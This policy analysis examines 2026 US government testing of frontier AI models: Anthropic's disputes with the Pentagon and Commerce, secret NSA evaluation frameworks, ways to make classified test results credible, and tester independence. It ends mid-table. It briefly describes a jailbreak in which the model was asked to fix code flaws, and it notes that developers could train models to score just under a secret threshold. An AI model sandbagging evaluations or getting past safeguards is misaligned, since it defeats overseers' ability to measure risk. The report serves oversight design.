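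The Pentagon's supporters think the California ruling overlooked a practical problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. This is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but it does not justify forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

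Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

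Anthropic kept cooperating with the government on testing while it fought the Pentagon in court. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use the model, and then gave government agencies access. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began using Mythos in April. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The military's access to a frontier model therefore shrank mostly because the Pentagon distrusted the developer.

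### The export-control order of June 12

Anthropic also let the government test Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and company staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

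The company said the letter gave no details. It believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

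In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem and said the dealings had created a lack of trust. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The warning apparently came from Amazon, which also builds AI models.

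Both accounts could be right, because a jailbreak can be narrow and still alarm officials who have just seen what Mythos can do. Transformer points out that the earlier feud makes it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt a company the administration dislikes. The Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration denied any connection to the feud. A review by other agencies might have made the denial more convincing, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there was none and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

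In late June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining restrictions. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Anthropic also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required the company to cooperate on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

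Anthropic thus accepted more than Trump's voluntary program calls for. The company had other reasons to settle, including its federal business and the stock offering it completed in November. It had also shared its models with government testers before June 12, so the threat does not explain all of its cooperation. But the June settlement made that sharing, which had been voluntary, a condition of selling its product.

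### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress and said OpenAI was working with officials toward a general release. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

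The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied because it had watched the government punish Anthropic, and that the Anthropic order is an implicit threat to every other developer. That explanation is plausible because the events were only two weeks apart, but it is an inference about motive. OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing work with the government, and it might have agreed without any threat to maintain good relations with its military customer.

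### What companies say about the voluntary program

In June, other leading developers were working out how to comply with Trump's order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Their main concern was uncertainty. Without clear rules, a company has to follow personalities and politics as well as policy. A developer could satisfy one official and annoy another, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's camp thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was not acting urgently enough, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

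Officials added to the uncertainty in August by briefing only a few companies on the framework, Semafor reported. If the other companies stay out of the program, lack of information will be a bigger reason than distrust, especially for newcomers, which have fewer contacts in Washington.

Developers also have reason to fear for their intellectual property. Thieves could steal a model from a government computer, as they stole EternalBlue from the NSA, and a company might suspect that officials would share its methods with a competitor that supplies the same agency. But in June the two companies most affected had other complaints. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair process, and Altman objected to the delay.

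In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains why companies may join despite their fears. Taking part can bring a competitive advantage, and a company has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. Reddy also cites the Council on Foreign Relations' view that developers will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". A company could stay out and bet that the government will not retaliate, but Reddy thinks few will after what happened to Anthropic.

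### A model of participation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how threats and trust affect a developer's choice. Suppose it believes there is a probability *p* that officials will leak or misuse its model, which would cost it an amount *L*. If it refuses to submit the model, there is a probability *q* that the government will punish it, at a cost of *R*. Leaving everything else aside, the developer submits the model if

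p × L < q × R

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a leak or misuse would cost each of three developers $400 million, and punishment for refusing to cooperate would cost each $1 billion. The developers differ only in how likely they think a leak or misuse is. Under a weak threat, the chance of punishment is 10%, so refusing has an expected cost of $100 million. Under a strong threat, the chance is 50% and the expected cost is $500 million.

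| Developer | Chance of leak or misuse | Expected cost of submitting | Weak threat | Strong threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5% | $20 million | Submits | Submits |
| Wary | 50% | $200 million | Refuses | Submits |
| Certain of misuse | 100% | $400 million | Refuses | Submits |

Under the strong threat, every developer takes part, even one with no trust in the testers, so full participation in the program would not show that developers trust the NSA. The real penalty could also be much larger than the invented one. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of Pentagon measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

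The threat works only if submitting a model makes punishment less likely. Suppose the government punishes 50% of developers that refuse and 35% of those that submit. Refusing then raises the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points, which adds $150 million to the developer's expected loss, so the wary developer goes back to refusing. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 but still lost the use of it for more than two weeks. Officials would answer that they acted because the company had refused to pause the release. If other developers conclude that cooperation gave Anthropic no protection, the order will have weakened the incentive to submit.

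Threats are also much less effective at getting developers to be candid. Officials can see whether a developer has handed over a model, but they can't easily see what it has left out, such as an internal test that went badly or strange behavior in a model that only its staff use. They can't punish an omission they don't know about. Suppose that telling the testers about such a problem would bring the developer $20 million worth of help in fixing it, but would cost $100 million if officials misused the information. A trusting developer that sees a 5% chance of misuse expects to lose $5 million and tells them, while a wary one that sees a 50% chance expects to lose $50 million and keeps quiet, however strong the threat for withholding the model itself.

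The June order gives developers a practical reason to stay silent, because a report of one jailbreak led the government to act against two models. A company that expects the same treatment might search less thoroughly for weaknesses or put less in writing. LawAI has the same concern about Germany's new institute.

The encryption scare, however, is evidence that distrust had not ended voluntary disclosure, at least where the developers shared the government's alarm. In the same year as these disputes, the companies volunteered news of progress that officials would hardly have known to ask about. They either trusted the agencies enough on that subject or thought the danger too great to keep to themselves.

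### Recruiting AI researchers

A testing body also needs staff, and some of the people it might hire have openly criticized the Pentagon. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's measures could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief in their personal capacities. Criticism also came from former intelligence and military officials, who wrote in an open letter that the label set a dangerous precedent. But people who sign a brief may still accept a government job, and 38 self-selected signers are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

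Clearance rules would keep many researchers out even if they trusted the agencies. The NSA hires only US citizens, while AI companies employ many people from abroad. Clearances can also take a long time. Anthropic waited 18 months for one covering the company as a whole, and individual employees need their own. A civilian laboratory can give foreign researchers unclassified work, and federally funded research centers can pay more than the civil service, but anyone who helps write the NSA's classified benchmark will need a clearance.

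The government has lost technical staff for reasons that have little to do with researchers' distrust of spy agencies. It forced out many of them, and the Brennan Center says the cuts lowered the morale of those who stayed. Axios reported in June that two more technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan at the White House and Thomas Lind in Cairncross's office, planned to leave. To separate the effects of distrust, pay and clearance rules, an agency would have to ask candidates why they withdrew or turned down its offers.

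### Foreign governments and customers

The June order affected foreigners most directly. Axios reported that leaders at the G7 summit that week discussed the need for "tech sovereignty" to avoid depending on American companies, though they also knew they could not do without the best American models. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said that Trump's own program to promote AI exports no longer seemed to matter to the people making decisions. Reddy, writing for an Indian policy newsletter, saw the new controls as another reason for countries to worry about who will get access to frontier models.

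Customers had a more immediate problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could break export rules if a foreign employee used a restricted model or its software automatically sent requests to one. A business with staff in several countries might have to control access to each new frontier model in case the government restricted it later.

These reactions are weak evidence of how foreigners see the NSA's role in testing, because they were about the Commerce Department's power to cut off access. Germany's National Security Council approved the plan for a German institute four days before the cutoff, so the plan was not a response to it.

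Foreign buyers could still object to the NSA in particular, because its testers may learn, weeks before anyone abroad, of flaws in software that foreign companies use. In his Pentagon memo, Michael objected to relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and a government in Europe or Asia could make the same objection to an American model that only American officials had examined.

Letting foreign governments run their own tests would answer part of that objection. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch, but the June order covered all foreign nationals, with no stated exception for allied testers. In July, after the Commerce Department lifted the order, the institute was testing Mythos 5.

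## Whether secret test results can be believed

What testers publish determines how much of a result outsiders can check. In 2026 the federal government became much more secretive about its tests of American models.

### The halt at CAISI

On June 9, a week after Trump signed his order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. They reportedly feared that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

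The halt was partial. CAISI has published reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the last jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's list of updates at NIST includes no report since June that is mainly about an American model.

American models still appear in these reports for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI published this score for the preview version of Mythos, the model that had helped cause the alarm, less than six weeks after the reported halt.

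The confidentiality that American developers expect explains this pattern better than security does. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a report on it would be more useful to a criminal than a report on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations.

Publication could be slow even before June. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders deliberated. On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the department to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) also asked why CAISI had removed documentation of its testing agreements with companies, and criticized it for not publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

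### A framework that only companies have seen

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's voluntary framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told the companies the text would stay private but that they planned a public event to promote it.

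Some of the contents leaked the same day. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The framework also says that it does not restrict open models after their release. Officials told the companies that they might add open models later, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet.

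During the 30-day review, the government would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to those planned for release. These terms should reassure a developer that fears theft, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use them.

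Trump's order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. In August a White House official conceded to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Defenders of the secrecy told the Daily Signal that national security was at stake and that the document was still changing.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under George W. Bush, said nobody understood well what would get a model into trouble. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text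 published. Most developers of open models had not seen it either.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation asked for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, made its own request on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. In its complaint, it said the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because models were already going through the review.

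In mid-September the White House science office handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots showing that almost everything of interest was blacked out. That month the two sides also reached an agreement on producing documents. But on October 30, twelve weeks after the request, Cairncross's office declined to produce the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

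The office sent an index with its refusal, describing each of the 30 records it withheld, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Asked for the program's legal authority, the office cited only a draft executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final one. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a covered model. The office withheld these partly because the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists.

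The office withheld the framework itself partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, though officials may have since classified all or part of the document. A judge could read the seven pages privately and order the release of whatever is not sensitive, but judges usually defer to agencies on secrecy. No court had ruled by early November, and the framework was still secret a month later.

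### What a tester could publish

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

**Test items** are the tasks themselves, with their answers. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which builds evaluations, developed a benchmark with CAISI and held back its 600 chemistry questions so that models could not train on them. GLM-5.2 shows why this matters. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Publishing some hacking tasks would also give away working attacks.

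Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret test. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. A classified benchmark could contain as many errors without anyone outside the government noticing.

**Methods** include the kinds of task, the scoring, the number of attempts and the settings. A developer could use them to work out which skills to hide, but they reveal few secrets, and a score means little without them. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten other tasks, which asked it to build attacks without stating a bad purpose. A tester who announced only that the model "refuses most malicious requests" would have misled people.

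Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to judge. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, or stop work on a skill when the model got close. Publishing it would also show foreign governments what level of hacking ability worries the United States. But a secret threshold leaves honest developers guessing and is easy to change for a favored company. Publishing a rough description, such as "able to attack a fully updated browser without human help", would give developers most of what they need to plan.

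Publishing results for a named model could steer attackers to the best tool, hurt a company's sales or reveal plans for a product it has not announced. The harm is smaller once the model has been released. UK AISI publishes such results on American models, and wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. Defenders need this information, because a bank that does not know what attackers can now do may put off security fixes.

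**The fact that a test took place** is the least dangerous thing to publish, and companies sometimes reveal it themselves. On July 21 Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Publication might still expose a company's launch plans or alarm its investors, so a tester could wait until the model is out. If testers never publish which models they tested, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or was never tested. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about the whole program in the institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, saying the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

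### A disputed result

Suppose the NSA finds that a new model is below the threshold and the developer releases it. A university researcher then gets the model to write a working attack on a web browser, and she doubts the finding. The testers may have used too few attempts or left the model's safeguards on. The threshold may be higher than she would set it, or an official may have changed the result. She cannot check any of this because she has no clearance and the NSA has said only that the model is not covered.

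She can run ExploitBench herself and compare her score with the ones CAISI published. A very high score would be good evidence that the model is dangerous. She could conclude much less from a low score, because CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and she can use only the public version with the safeguards on. She would not learn where the threshold is from either result.

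She could also look for a British result. According to Just Security, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days, reporting an ExploitBench score of 32%. If British testers had the unreleased version of the disputed model and published its score, she would have a second opinion from people who do not answer to the US president. But they would need the developer's cooperation, and they would not be applying the NSA's threshold.

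For anything more, she would need the NSA to open part of its work. Governments have done this with secret programs in several ways, with mixed results.

### Open competitions

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers to design a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard, whose unexplained tables had made people suspicious for two decades. It accepted 15 designs from teams around the world and required them to explain their choices in public. Cryptographers spent two years trying to break the designs and discussing them at open conferences. NIST cut the field to five in 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA reviewed the finalists but did not run the contest. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for top secret information.

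This has the best record of the precedents here, in sharp contrast to Dual EC, the random number generator that NIST accepted on the NSA's assurance. But a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas publishing a test question compromises the test. NIST could therefore run a competition to design a hacking benchmark, covering the kinds of task, the number of attempts and the scoring. Cleared staff could then write the secret tasks to fit the winning design.

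The researcher could then check whether the test covers browser attacks and whether testers are supposed to switch the safeguards off, but not whether the NSA followed the design when it tested this model.

### Cleared outside advisers

Since 2015 the secret surveillance court has been able to hear outside lawyers with security clearances argue against the government. In 2018 these lawyers objected to the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages, and the court agreed with much of what they said. The government appealed and lost in 2019. The FBI then had to record which of its searches were for Americans, and its agents had to write down a reason before reading the messages those searches turned up.

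But the ruling did not quickly change what agents did, since many of the FBI's improper searches came after it, in 2020 and early 2021. The judges also decide when to call on the advisers. No adviser took part in the applications to monitor Carter Page, where someone assigned to challenge the FBI's account might have caught its errors.

For AI testing, a panel of cleared experts could read the NSA's records and hear complaints from people without clearances. The researcher could send the panel her attack. The members could check whether the test had included anything similar, how many attempts the model had and how close it came to the threshold, then tell her whether her evidence changed their view of the result. She would have to trust the panel, but its word would be more credible than the NSA's word about itself, particularly if she knows some of the members by reputation. The surveillance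 court's advisers are credible partly because judges appoint them, so a panel chosen by the NSA director would be less convincing.

### Public reports on classified programs

The oversight board's 2014 report on phone records is the clearest American case of an outside body reading secret files and contradicting what officials had told the public. Later that year, the board got the government to declassify more than 100 facts for its report on Section 702, so readers could see its reasoning as well as its conclusions.

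A reviewer who is free to disagree with security agencies can also help them. In 2016 David Anderson, a barrister who had served as the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed their powers to collect data in bulk. He and his team had clearances, questioned officials and studied about 60 secret cases. He published a report finding a proven need for three of the four powers and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, bulk hacking of devices. That autumn Parliament passed the law containing these powers.

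A report of this kind on model testing would cover the whole program over a year or more. The researcher could learn how often models the NSA had found to be below the threshold later proved capable of serious attacks, and whether officials had ever overruled the testers. She might find her own case among the examples. She could also compare officials' public claims, including the claim that the government had turned back dangerous models, with the reviewer's account.

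This would come too late to affect the release of the model she was worried about. The phone program had been under court supervision for more than seven years when the board reported on it.

### Paired classified and public reports

Agencies sometimes publish a public version of a secret report. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, and days later they published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper left out many of the phrases that marked uncertainty, as well as the Air Force's dissent on whether Iraq was developing drones to deliver biological weapons. The public therefore got a more confident account than Congress did, and the main claims in both versions were wrong.

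The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, handles its pairs of classified and public reports better. When it publishes a version of a classified report, it says what kinds of information it left out and whether the objectives and methods are the same. Its auditors don't work for the agency they describe, so they are much less tempted to make the findings look better.

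A public version of the NSA's report on the disputed model could omit the tasks and the flaws but still give the conclusion, the test conditions, any dissent among the testers and the margin. The margin greatly affects how certain the finding is. Suppose the threshold were a score of 45 on ExploitBench and the model scored 44, with a standard error of 1.1 points, about what CAISI reports for the American models. There would be roughly an 18% chance that its true score was 45 or higher. "Below the threshold" would be accurate for a score of 44 or 5, but the researcher would have a much better case against the finding if the score were 44.

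She would still have to trust that the public version matched the secret one, and the Iraq paper shows that it may not. Congressional staff with clearances could compare the two versions and say publicly whether they match. A cryptographic fingerprint of the classified report, published the day the NSA finished it, would also let them check whether anyone rewrote the report after the researcher complained.

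## Whether a testing body can stay independent of the White House

Every way of opening up secret tests relies on someone willing to contradict the White House. Since January 2025 President Trump has removed many officials whose job was to do that, in civilian bodies as well as spy agencies. A civilian AI tester could therefore face the same pressure as the NSA.

### The watchdogs

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the NSA's phone records program unlawful, was among the first bodies to lose members. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten received emails on January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, asking them to resign within two days. They refused, and the White House dismissed them along with a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. Felten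 was the computer scientist who had told NIST in 2014 that the NSA had very probably built a back door into one of NIST's standards. Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only active member left.

The White House held that the president may remove anyone who exercises his executive authority, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). LeBlanc and Felten sued, and on May 21, 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the government to reinstate them. The law does not expressly protect the board's members from dismissal, but Walton thought that Congress had protected them implicitly by creating a nonpartisan board of experts to oversee the executive branch. He said that unlimited power to fire them would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board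 members were illegal, judge rules*).

The Justice Department appealed, arguing that Congress had given the members no clear protection. The appeals court in Washington suspended the reinstatement in July 2025, and in October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute. The case was apparently still open on November 13, 2026, when James (2026) asked the court to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

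Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside their own agencies. Trump dismissed 17 of them in the first week of his second term, citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Presidents already had to give Congress 30 days' notice of such dismissals. In his first term Trump had dismissed inspectors general with no explanation beyond a loss of confidence, and in 2022 Congress tried to prevent this by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reports. In 2025 Trump gave neither the required notice nor the required reasons.

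Eight of the 17 sued, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given the required notice and dismissed them again a month later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

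### The security agencies

On April 3, 2025, Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who ran both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The NSA's civilian deputy director, Wendy Noble, also lost her post. The administration gave no public reason. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had met Trump the day before, said the two had been disloyal to him. A president can relieve a general of a command at any time, so Haugh had no obvious grounds to sue. Under Executive Order 14409, the person in Haugh's old job decides which AI models are dangerous enough for government testing.

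In November 2020 Trump fired CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, after the agency had publicly contradicted his claims of a stolen election. In April 2025 he revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered an investigation of him. The administration justified its cuts at CISA by saying that the agency had spent its time on censorship instead of protecting networks, referring to CISA's work on false claims about elections. The Brennan Center reports that as of June 2026 CISA had gone without a Senate-confirmed head for all of Trump's second term, and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

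The Office of the Director of National Intelligence shrank too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced she would cut its staff by nearly half. She called the office bloated and accused the intelligence agencies of leaks and of using intelligence as a political weapon. Her temporary successor, Bill Pulte, made further cuts before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*).

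The firing most relevant to an AI tester happened at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is not a security agency but, like NIST, measures things and publishes the results. On August 1, 2025, Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, over weak employment figures the bureau had published hours earlier. He said the figures were rigged but produced no evidence.

### The argument for presidential control

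Supporters of these removals say that voters cannot hold anyone responsible for an agency the president does not control. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the removal power belongs to "any president", so a Democrat would have it too. Chief Justice John Roberts has made the same argument, adding that officials who are free of the president are still subject to politics because they tend to become more dependent on Congress, which controls their budgets and can summon them to hearings.

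This argument is strong for AI. Suppose a commission blocked a model that could have helped hospitals repair their software, and hackers then attacked the hospitals. Voters could not remove the commissioners, and the president could truthfully say that the decision was not his. The argument is weaker for a body that only measures models, because a wrong measurement can be corrected and the official who acts on it remains accountable.

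The complaint that the agencies had become political also has some basis. The FBI misled a court about Carter Page and improperly searched Section 702 data for January 6 suspects. But the public knows about the errors in the Page case because an inspector general investigated them, and the oversight board exposed the weaknesses of the phone program. A president who wanted to end such abuses would need more such watchdogs. Trump did keep Michael Horowitz, who wrote the report on the Page case, when he fired other inspectors general.

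### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution specifies how presidents appoint senior officials but not how they remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, reasoning that a president responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out must be able to choose the officials who do it.

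Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had claimed none of these. The justices ruled against him. They reasoned that the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress later gave similar protection to dozens of agencies.

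The Court narrowed the exception from the 1980s on. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, and in 2020 it refused to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sole director from removal at will.

Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, writing that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to overrule whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC is executive because it writes rules that bind companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues them in federal court. Under the ruling, anyone who uses such powers must be removable by the president at will.

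Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote in dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The dissenters also found nothing about removal in the Constitution's text, and thought the historical record much less clear than Roberts did.

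The majority left room for two exceptions. One is for the Federal Reserve, which the Court treats as a successor to the early national banks. The same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could stay in her job during her lawsuit. An AI authority has no such predecessor, so it could not use this exception.

The other opening matters more for AI testing. Roberts wrote that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not answer to the president in this way, and that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". He cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform.

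### What the ruling means for an AI authority

An authority that could fine developers, set binding thresholds or keep a model off the market would be applying a law to private companies, which is how Roberts defined executive power. Congress could create it, but the president could dismiss its leaders at any time. Mark and Scher, who want the government to approve AI models before release, cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one precedent because a company needs its permission to build a reactor and again to run it. Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

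A body that only tested models and published the results would have a much better claim to independence, particularly if developers took part voluntarily. The oversight board is the nearest existing example, since it investigates and reports but cannot issue orders. Its case is a poor guide in one respect, because the judges could rule against it simply because Congress never wrote its members' protection from removal into law. A law creating an AI tester would need to state that protection. Lower courts are still working out the limits of *Slaughter*. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that appeals judges in Washington considered the removal of members of two obscure boards on November 17.

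Congress also has to consider that a court might strike down the leaders' protection from dismissal. When the Supreme Court does this, it normally leaves the rest of the law in place, so the agency keeps all its powers but comes under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers to agencies that weren't independent. Taking those powers back would require a new law, which Gorsuch expects a president to veto. Legislators could guard against this by writing into the law that the authority's power to block models would end if a court removed its leaders' protection.

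The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other tools that survive the ruling. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present for a decision (a quorum), or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the president's opponents. The service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. Delay would be a problem for a tester, which may have only 30 days with a model.

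### The commission that certifies voting machines

The first test of these ideas came ten days after *Slaughter*, at an agency whose work resembles AI evaluation. Congress created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002, after the disputed 2000 presidential election. It writes voluntary standards for voting machines, accredits the laboratories that test them and certifies the machines that pass. It has four seats, no more than two for either party, and needs three votes to act.

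One Republican had resigned in April 2026. On July 9 Trump removed the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, and let the remaining Republican, Christy McCormick, resign. The White House cited *Slaughter* and said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. It gave no specific reason. But Nextgov/FCW's *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (2026) points out that the commission had earlier declined to require proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form. Trump had ordered that requirement, but a federal judge had blocked that part of his order.

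The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) explains that Congress deliberately made the commission a support agency and let it write regulations on only two subjects. The commission could therefore have argued that it was the kind of body the *Slaughter* ruling did not affect, but the White House treated the ruling as settling the matter.

The commission's staff kept working. Verified Voting, a group that promotes secure elections, said that testing and certification could continue under the existing rules but policy decisions could not. When the commission lost its quorum in earlier years, updates to the standards and the accreditation of laboratories fell behind. Voting machines change slowly enough that a delay like that is tolerable, but a hacking benchmark for AI models that nobody could update for a year would be nearly useless.

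### Five designs compared

The table shows who would control each of five possible testing bodies. The first row describes CAISI as it is now, and the other rows describe what the law would normally allow.

| Body | Who appoints its head | Who can dismiss the head | Who pays | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
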